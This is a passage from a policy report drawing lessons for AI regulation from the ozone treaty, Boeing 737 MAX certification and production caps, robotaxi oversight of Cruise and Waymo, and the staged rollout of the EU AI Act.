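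Verification partly succeeded in this case. The treaty relies on countries to report their own production and has no inspectors who can enter a factory uninvited. Outsiders still caught the cheating, and it largely stopped within about a year of exposure, but it had gone on for some six years by then. Tracing it also took some luck, because the monitoring stations happened to be downwind, and much of the world has none nearby.

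The parties have not fixed that weakness. Measurements of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that escapes as a by-product of making other chemicals, show more of it in the air than countries' reported emissions account for. In November 2026 the parties encouraged one another to share data voluntarily but could not agree on terms for new monitoring stations.

### Recovery, and the chemicals that remain outside

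The 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept their policies in place. American researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records, by average area at the peak of the season, after an unusually small one in 2025. An unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over the pole, explains much of the difference. The amount of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica is a better guide to the treaty's effect. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that this amount has dropped by about a third since around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared.

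Three conditions made this possible. Only a few companies made the chemicals, so governments could control supply without policing every refrigerator owner. Emissions from one country could be measured in another, an advantage that anyone trying to verify limits on AI would not have. Substitutes were available, or close enough that a firm deadline could bring them to market.

The treaty has made less progress where one of these conditions is missing. Factories may still use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock, the raw material for other products, on the old assumption that very little escapes. Reimann and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption against atmospheric measurements. IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* reports that they project 3.6% of production will leak, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.5%. Without new measures,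 the leaks could delay ozone recovery at middle latitudes by six to eleven years. The parties had already postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025.

Nitrous oxide also destroys ozone, but much of what people emit comes from fertilised soil on millions of farms, and farmers have no simple replacement for fertiliser. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed only to ask the panels for more information about the gas, and withdrew the proposal almost at once. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks, records that delegates still had a heated debate, and some insisted that the gas lay outside the treaty's scope.

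## Passenger aircraft: learning from accidents, and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. A similar failure to share a warning occurred among nuclear operators a few years later, at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. By then, aviation had begun to build a system for passing such lessons between airlines.

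### How a lesson becomes a rule

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the cause, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the rules. In 1975 Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, because a regulator's own decisions may have contributed to a crash. The NTSB can only recommend changes. The FAA must reply within ninety days and explain any refusal. Nobody can use the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for airlines and manufacturers to cooperate.

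Crashes are too rare to provide enough lessons on their own, so the system also collects reports of near misses. The FAA set up a reporting scheme after the Dulles crash, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes names from the reports before sharing them. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, though accidents and crimes don't qualify.

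If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design probably share, it issues an airworthiness directive. The directive sets out what operators must inspect, repair or change, and by when. It is illegal to fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. In an emergency the FAA can issue a directive within days, without asking for comments first, which is far quicker than the EPA's thirty-three months on soot. Aviation safety was one of the five programmes that McCray and colleagues accepted as planned adaptation.

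Airlines also share information before anything has gone wrong. Since 2007 many have sent data from routine flights to MITRE, a non-profit organisation, which pools the data so that no airline can inspect a competitor's. Unlike most of INPO's utilities, airlines compete for the same customers. They share anyway, probably because a crash frightens every airline's passengers and keeping a safety lesson secret gives an airline little commercial advantage.

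The system can still miss an obvious warning. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners had already been recorded there in a little over three years, but nobody had moved the helicopter route.

### How much safer flying has become

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and his colleague Jan Reig Torra have estimated the worldwide risk that a passenger boarding a commercial flight will die in an accident or attack. The risk fell almost fortyfold, from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, even though the later period includes both 737 MAX crashes.

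It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from regulation. Jet engines also became more reliable, weather forecasts improved, and pilots could practise emergencies in simulators. Regulation helped some of these advances spread. Engineers invented a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and the FAA required airliners to carry it after the Dulles crash. A joint team of US officials and airlines reports that the risk of dying on an American airline fell by 83% in the decade after 1998, but that figure reflects every cause of the improvement, and the team was assessing its own work.

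Comparing countries gives a rough idea of how much institutions matter. Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk in the most dangerous group of countries was more than thirty times that in the safest group. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same aircraft, so technology can't explain most of the gap. Oversight probably explains a good deal of it, along with money, training, airports and air traffic control.

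### New engines on an old design

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with new engines that promised to cut fuel use by up to 15%. Boeing planned to respond with an entirely new aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how quickly that plan changed. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737. That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that he was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. By August Boeing had launched the re-engined 737 MAX. One analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

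The 737 dated from the 1960s and sat close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher up. In some conditions this made the nose tend to rise, which could lead to a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly even when the nose was not too high.

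Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator, which would save airlines time and money. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

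This gave Boeing a reason to make new features look familiar. At a meeting in June 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact." In 2016 the FAA accepted computer-based training that took about two hours. When a rule adds costs for anything that counts as new, firms have a reason to argue that their product doesn't. Similarly, a computing threshold may lead AI developers to split their models.

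### What Boeing's certifiers knew

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates much of the work. At Boeing, it relied on "authorized representatives", Boeing employees with permission to act on the agency's behalf. They understood the aircraft well, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

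The House committee found four cases in which these representatives didn't pass on important information about the MAX. The most serious case concerned a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic". At least four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it was not required to share the result.

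In 2015 one representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In March 2016 Boeing nevertheless gave the software more power to move the tail at low speed, without repeating its analysis of possible failures. Hours after managers approved the change, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The chief engineer who had approved the redesign later told the committee that he hadn't known MCAS relied on one sensor.

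Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report's account of these events is hard to dismiss because it rests largely on Boeing's own emails and documents.

### Between the two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. They landed safely. The captain recorded the warnings but not the remedy. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft, MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times, and all 189 people on board died.

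On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond if the tail moved by itself. A draft had mentioned MCAS, but officials deleted the reference. The agency completed a risk analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. It predicted 15.4 more fatal accidents over about 45 years if nobody fixed the fault, assuming the fleet eventually reached 4,800 aircraft (Marco News, *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*, 2019). The expected deaths came to more than 2,900, according to the House report. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer accidents.

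The estimated average of about one crash every three years was for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, of which only a few hundred were flying at the time. By a rough calculation, at the same risk per aircraft, the chance of another crash in the few months Boeing needed to fix the software would have been only about 1%, which may help explain why officials thought they could wait. But the Lion Air crash had happened within seventeen months of the first passenger flight, when the fleet was even smaller, and the estimate implied only about a 1% chance of a crash in that time. A single crash is weak statistical evidence, but it should have made the FAA suspect that the true risk was much higher than estimated.

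Aerospace America reports that Steve Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, defended the decision to keep the fleet flying by saying the agency had believed its emergency directive was sufficient. The directive relied on pilots to recognise a fault amid several misleading alarms, and the 2012 simulator test had suggested this might take them too long. The FAA did not publish its risk analysis, so airlines and foreign regulators couldn't judge it. A year later, the FAA's head of aviation safety told committee staff that he wasn't familiar with its details.

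On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. China grounded the MAX the next day, despite the cost to its airlines, which owned nearly a hundred of the jets. The European Union followed on 12 March and Canada on 13 March. The FAA grounded it later on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage had linked the two crashes. It had wanted proof of a common cause before grounding the aircraft, while the other regulators chose to keep it on the ground until it was proven safe.

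### Changing the certification rules

The United States grounded the MAX for twenty months. Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and to activate only once per event, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training after all. European regulators, who had relied heavily on the FAA's approval, insisted on doing their own review of the flight controls.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any significant changes to them, so Boeing could no longer redesign MCAS without telling the agency. The FAA must approve each company employee who certifies on its behalf and assign that person an FAA adviser. Managers who pressure these employees can be fined. Before delegating work on a new and critical design feature, the FAA must review the assumptions behind it.

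One provision of the law soon came under commercial pressure. It required aircraft certified after December 2022 to have a modern system for showing pilots which alarm matters most, and the 737 lacks one. When the deadline came, the FAA had not yet approved the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, and Boeing had said it might cancel the largest. Congress exempted both in return for other safety improvements, which Boeing must also fit to MAX jets already in service. This may have been a sensible bargain, since pilots benefit from similar cockpits across a fleet, but it also shows that a statutory deadline is hard to enforce when a large manufacturer can't meet it.

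The FAA became more careful about what it delegated. When it approved the smaller version in August 2026, it said it had itself performed or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerts, in a process that took almost a decade (FAA, 2026).

### A speed limit on an assembly line

The new certification rules didn't deal with how Boeing built its aircraft. Four months before the Lion Air crash, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory, warned managers that schedule pressure was harming quality. When he later said that the military would stop production in such a situation, the head of the 737 programme allegedly replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization," and Boeing kept increasing output.

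On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off a new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers had left out the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Later that month the FAA barred Boeing from increasing MAX production beyond 38 a month. FTN News' *Boeing raises 737 Max output to 47 aircraft a month* notes that Boeing had previously faced no formal limit, and Shepardson and Catchpole call the cap unprecedented.

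The FAA set the cap at 38, the rate Boeing said it had just reached, rather than calculating how many aircraft Boeing could safely build. The cap held production at that level while inspectors found out what was wrong. In an audit soon afterwards, Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks on its production line. Boeing and the FAA then agreed on six measures to monitor, including parts shortages, hours spent correcting mistakes and work postponed to a later stage.

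Yamat and Funk (2025) report that the cap rose to 42 in October 2025 after extensive inspections of the production lines. In May 2026 Boeing passed a final "capstone review" for a rate of 47. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports that Boeing had tested its system at the higher rate before that review. Boeing expects to keep raising the rate by five about every six months, eventually reaching 63. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that the main factory couldn't reach 57 with its current safety and quality processes, so the company is opening another line elsewhere.

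This is close to the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. The FAA could also enforce the cap unusually easily, because no airliner can enter service without an airworthiness certificate, and in 2019 the agency had taken over issuing these for every new MAX. It gave that job back to Boeing in July 2026 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*), after an eight-month safety review (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*).

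The cap's effect on safety is harder to judge. For most of 2024 Boeing built far fewer than 38 a month because of its own quality problems and a strike, and it returned to that rate only in the spring of 2025. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that by September 2026 a shortage of wings was delaying steady production at 47 a month. The cap may have mattered most because managers knew in advance that they couldn't earn more by hurrying. It limits only how fast Boeing builds, so it would not have exposed a design flaw like the one in MCAS.

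Airbus gained from Boeing's troubles. The two companies delivered almost the same number of aircraft in 2018, but in 2024 Airbus delivered 766 and Boeing 348. In October 2025 the A320 family overtook the 737 as the most-delivered airliner in history. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* reports that Chinese airlines had ordered or committed to about 700 Airbus jets since July 2022. In May 2026 Boeing secured its first large Chinese order in nearly a decade, for 200 aircraft.

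Most of this shift came from the earlier grounding or from trade tensions with China, not from the cap. The cap also lost Boeing fewer customers than it might have in another industry, because Airbus had its own engine shortages and a waiting list of many years, so airlines couldn't easily switch. In 2026 Boeing still had more than 6,200 aircraft on order, and new customers for a MAX faced a wait into the 2030s. A regulator that slows down one company does it less harm when its rival has no spare capacity. AI developers may not have that protection, since customers can often sign up with a rival within minutes.

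### Competition or delegation?

Competition clearly shaped the MAX. Boeing dropped its plan for a new aircraft within months because it feared losing a major customer, and its promise to Southwest meant that admitting pilots needed simulator training would cost it money. But Airbus faced the same competition and also put new engines on an old design, without a comparable disaster. The A320 sat higher off the ground, so larger engines were easier to fit. Airlines and manufacturers had also competed hard throughout the decades in which flying became much safer.

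Weak delegation better explains why nobody stopped MCAS, since several people acting for the FAA knew about the danger but the agency didn't. But delegation isn't a complete explanation. The FAA had used company engineers for decades, and European regulators use them too. A special committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective overall, though it recommended improvements. The FAA itself approved the two-hour training and decided to keep the fleet flying after the first crash. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training about how MCAS worked, and such false information could have led the agency to the wrong decision even if it had delegated nothing.

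The two explanations complement each other. Competition gave Boeing a motive to play down MCAS, and delegation left the warnings with Boeing's own employees. If independent engineers had seen the 2012 test, they would probably have demanded a second sensor or better training, however badly Boeing wanted to catch Airbus. Less competition might have given Boeing more time, but the FAA would still have lacked the information it needed. Delegation therefore seems the better target for reform, and unlike competition, it is something a regulator can change. Embedded evaluators in AI companies would have access similar to that of Boeing's representatives, so their value would depend heavily on who pays them, who can dismiss them and whether they must report their findings to someone outside the company.

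## Automated vehicles: permits, crash reports and recalls

Unlike airliners, cars in the United States don't need federal approval of their design. Manufacturers certify for themselves that a car meets the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not how well a car drives itself. Driverless taxis have spread without such a test. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, gave about 10,000 paid rides a week in the spring of 2023. Three years later it was giving more than half a million, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Without a finished standard for automated driving, American regulators have relied on state permits, crash reports and recalls.

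### Permission in stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a company to test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's utilities commission. Under rules the DMV adopted in April 2026, a light vehicle must cover 50,000 test miles at each stage and a heavy truck 500,000 (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

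This resembles the pilot in the two-period example, but it is very small. American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once every 500,000 miles, so an average driver would probably cover 50,000 miles without one. The test can screen out a car that drives badly, but it can't show that a car drives as well as a person, so most of the learning has to come after deployment.

The new rules therefore require more than mileage. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), they require a safety case, which is a documented argument, open to outside review, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The rules also provide for emergency geofencing, which keeps driverless cars out of a specified area.

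Washington, D.C., considered a bill that would instead have capped robotaxis at 200 per company and 800 in total, but a council committee rejected it in November 2026, according to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. The incoming mayor said the city couldn't be a "guinea pig", while a local business leader didn't want Maryland or Virginia to take the lead. Waymo already operates in fifteen other cities, so it can make sense for Washington to wait and learn from their experience without sharing the risk. This wouldn't work if every city waited, because there would be no experience to learn from.

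### What Cruise left out

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, was Waymo's closest rival. In August 2023 the utilities commission allowed both to charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. On the night of 2 October a human driver in the city hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her before it stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about twenty feet. She survived with serious injuries.

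When Cruise staff met officials the next day, more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate. The staff meant to play the video and let officials draw their own conclusions. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The DMV, which said it had learned about the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.

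The DMV acted in 22 days, compared with more than four months between the first 737 MAX crash and the American grounding. Its decision was easier because it affected one company with a few hundred cars, whereas airlines had built their timetables around the 737 MAX. The DMV could also withdraw the company's permit without first proving that the technology was defective.

Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for its incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false one. It resumed some testing with human drivers, but GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand.

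Waymo gained most from this. By October 2024 it was giving about 150,000 paid rides a week and had just raised $5.6 billion in an investment round led by its parent, Alphabet. Waymo had begun as a Google project in 2009 and expanded slowly, while GM had been aiming for $1 billion in revenue from Cruise by 2025. This contrast suggests but does not prove that the market rewarded caution.

However, riders couldn't punish Cruise for something they didn't know about. Fines of $2 million were minor for a company that had absorbed $10 billion. The DMV's suspension was the real penalty, and competition made it worse because a rival could keep operating and win over Cruise's customers. That risk gives a company a commercial reason to be candid if it expects the regulator to discover what it withholds. This evidence comes from only one pair of companies, though, and Alphabet was willing to fund losses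 for longer than GM was.

### Crash reports without mileage

In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes because the notices it had been receiving were limited and inconsistent (Ballard Spahr, 2023). Its Standing General Order covers automated driving systems, which drive without human supervision within set conditions, and the more common driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person watches the road. Companies must report certain crashes if the system was in use at any point in the thirty seconds before impact.

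NHTSA can amend the order quickly, without a full rulemaking, because the order rests on the agency's power to investigate defects. The agency amended it in 2023 and again in 2025. The 2025 version kept the basic structure and reduced the reporting burden. Sidley Austin's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* mentions earlier speculation that the Trump administration would repeal the order. Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2025) describes how the 2025 version extended the deadline for reports from one day to five. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, and duplicate reports of a crash that another company had already reported.

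Some of these changes may improve the data. A company with five days to report can check what happened first, although Cruise's problem was not a lack of time. Duplicates had made the totals harder to interpret, and NHTSA warns that the figures in some of its charts add up to more than the number of crashes.

Critics' more basic objection, which the 2025 amendment didn't address, is that the order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. A company with 100 crashes in 100 million miles has one-tenth the crash rate of a company with 10 crashes in 1 million miles, yet it looks ten times worse in a simple count. The reports also include no comparison group of human drivers. NHTSA can use them to spot patterns that need investigating, which was their original purpose, but not to determine which company is safer.

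Several proposals would add the missing figures. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) describes a draft House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, that would replace the order with a national database and require quarterly reports of miles driven in commercial service. Congress has not passed it. California's 2026 rules expand data reporting within the state, according to S&P Global's *California DMV adopts comprehensive autonomous vehicle rules for light- and heavy-duty fleets*. Comparing crash rates nationally still depends on companies publishing their mileage.

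### How safe is Waymo?

Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate. The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, by Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers (2025), covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. The team built its benchmark from police crash records and estimates of how many miles people drove in the same areas. It excluded freeways and adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drove most, because busy streets have more crashes.

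| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 85% lower |
| Pedestrian injured | 92% lower |
| Cyclist injured | 82% lower |
| Motorcyclist injured | 82% lower |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 96% lower |

Waymo's own figures have stayed similar as its mileage has grown. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites the company's claim of 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries.

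The obvious weakness is that Waymo employees did the analysis. A study with the insurer Swiss Re offers a partial check, although Waymo staff co-wrote it too. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers with similar exposure. Insurance claims depend largely on who was liable, so they aren't equivalent to a count of every crash. Both results favor Waymo, and the differences are too large for a modest error in the benchmark to explain. But the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't prove that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

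Neither study provides much evidence about deaths, because they are so rare. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, which works out to fewer than one in 56.7 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. At the human rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would average three deaths over that distance and have only about a 5% chance of none.

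Even that calculation assumes a record with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo is very unlikely to have caused that death, but a simple count of deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars would include it.

Crash rates also don't capture some kinds of harm. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock. A whole fleet that stalls at once can block ambulances and fire engines, and a pilot with only a few cars is unlikely to reveal this problem.

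### Recalls that never reach a garage

In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo cars were passing stopped school buses. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo finished updating its software in November and filed a recall in December, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A robotaxi recall can mean sending new software to the fleet, and Waymo's cars stayed on the road.

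A year later NHTSA opened a second investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the violations it had identified came after the fix. This suggests that the fix was incomplete, but not that it had no effect, since Waymo's cars may have encountered many more school buses after the update and NHTSA has not published a rate that would allow a comparison. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, but this is also weak evidence, because a citation requires someone to catch the violation and most schools close for the summer. Software may not have been the only cause. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) describes a January case in which a remote worker gave a car the wrong answer at a school bus and the car drove on.

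Waymo can respond quickly. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the company put interim restrictions on all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day and began a recall four days later. Airlines, by contrast, must carry out an emergency directive on each aircraft.

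It takes much longer to find out whether a fix works. Also in April, Waymo cars began entering closed construction zones on freeways, which its main safety comparison had left out. After at least 13 incidents in Phoenix and San Francisco, the company stopped using freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Waymo later returned to freeways, but in November the California DMV barred it from the state's freeways because of repeated incidents in construction zones, and the company halted freeway driving nationwide.

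The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports two more recalls that month, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where an officer is directing traffic. Nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents. The DMV's ban shows one advantage of a permit over a recall, because the agency could stop the dangerous activity while the company was still working on a remedy, without shutting down the rest of the service.

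Waymo says it welcomes discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that keeps changing. One sensible change would be to require companies to measure how often a fault occurs before and after an update and report both rates to NHTSA. The agency might then learn within weeks that a remedy was failing, instead of opening an inquiry a year later.

### Federal rules at the end of 2026

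Congress had not passed a general law on automated vehicles by early December 2026. A House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 in February, but Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against that draft, as Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports. The bill would require a federal safety standard by September 2027 and limit the authority of state and local governments. Companies dislike following different rules in each state, but the states have supplied much of the practical oversight so far, so a law that removed their permit powers before the federal standard worked would leave a gap.

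A separate highway bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard for driverless trucks, under which manufacturers must show, through a safety case, that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) quotes Marc Scribner, a transport analyst, who says people don't yet agree on a suitable performance standard or how to test it. A safety case avoids that problem by letting each company propose its own evidence, though the regulator then needs enough expertise to judge it. Peters, Fischer and Little's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports that a committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May. The full House never voted on it, and the next Congress will probably take up the subject, according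 to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026).

NHTSA has moved faster on removing old requirements than on adding new ones. In 2026 it proposed dropping the rules that require a brake pedal and manual turn signal controls in vehicles that no human will drive. These changes are reasonable, since passengers in a driverless taxi don't need to signal turns. In July the agency said it would also begin work on "behavioral competencies", meaning tests of how the vehicle drives. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that officials want to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Even if they do, the first federal driving standard could arrive more than eight years after Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix.

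### Lighter rules and competition with China

Supporters of lighter rules often point to China. Sedgwick (2025) describes the April 2025 federal framework, which eased crash reporting, as partly a way to keep the United States competitive with China. Bob Latta, the SELF DRIVE Act's sponsor, makes a similar argument for a single national standard.

China was tightening its own rules at the time. Its carmakers had been competing to advertise "smart driving", and in February 2025 BYD, the largest maker of electric cars, announced that it would put driver assistance in even its cheapest models. On 29 March a Xiaomi SU7 with its assistance system on reached a construction zone on a motorway in Anhui province at 116 kilometres an hour. The system warned the driver, who took over, but seconds later the car hit a concrete barrier, killing three university students.

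Eighteen days after the crash, China's industry ministry called in carmakers and told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for assistance systems, and not to test unfinished features on customers through software updates. In September Xiaomi recalled more than 116,000 cars for a software fix, and the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance, intended to apply to new models from 2027. Because the rules applied to all carmakers, toning down its claims put no company at a disadvantage in the Chinese market.

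The comparison with Waymo is imperfect, because the Xiaomi system relied on a human to supervise it. China also kept supporting more advanced automation, and in December 2025 it approved two models that can drive themselves in limited conditions. Still, the Chinese government evidently didn't think safety rules would make its carmakers lose their lead.

The competition argument is weaker still inside the United States, where a federal rule finalised in early 2025 already bars most Chinese passenger cars. Business Today's *US lawmakers move to block Chinese automakers from roads until 2042* describes a bill that would write such a ban into statute. Waymo can still lose business to Chinese robotaxi companies abroad, but it has to satisfy local regulators there, however light US rules are.

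## The EU AI Act: a law written to be updated

American regulators let driverless taxis spread before anyone had finished a standard for how well they should drive. The European Union instead passed a general AI law first and expected officials, experts and companies to settle many of the technical details before the law's duties took effect.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 (AGORA, *EU AI Act*). After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the last two stages (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

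| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing |
| 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices |

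The high-risk duties are the heaviest, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Most developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties. They must document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. If a model could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack.

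### Which parts can change, and which have changed

The Act contains more mechanisms for revision than most laws. Schrepel examined eight recent EU digital laws and found the Act's combination of yearly and four-yearly reviews "arguably, unprecedented" among them. By December 2026, officials had used only some of these mechanisms.

| Part of the Act | Used by December 2026? | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
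| List of high-risk uses (Article 7) | Reviewed, but apparently not changed | First review published nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force |
| Computing threshold (Article 51) | Apparently not changed | – |
| Code of practice (Article 56) | Yes | About 11 months after the Act entered into force |
| Harmonised standards (Article 40) | Still delayed in July 2026 | More than three years after the Commission asked for them |
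| Regulatory sandboxes (Article 57) | Deadline postponed | Due August 2027 instead of August 2026 |
| Scheduled reviews (Article 112) | One yearly report | Broader reviews due from August 2028 |

The Commission can add, change or remove high-risk uses through a delegated act, which updates less essential parts of a law without new legislation. A new use must belong to one of eight areas listed in the Act and be at least as risky as the uses already on the list. The Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This is slow compared with an emergency directive for aircraft, but it could be much faster than passing a law.

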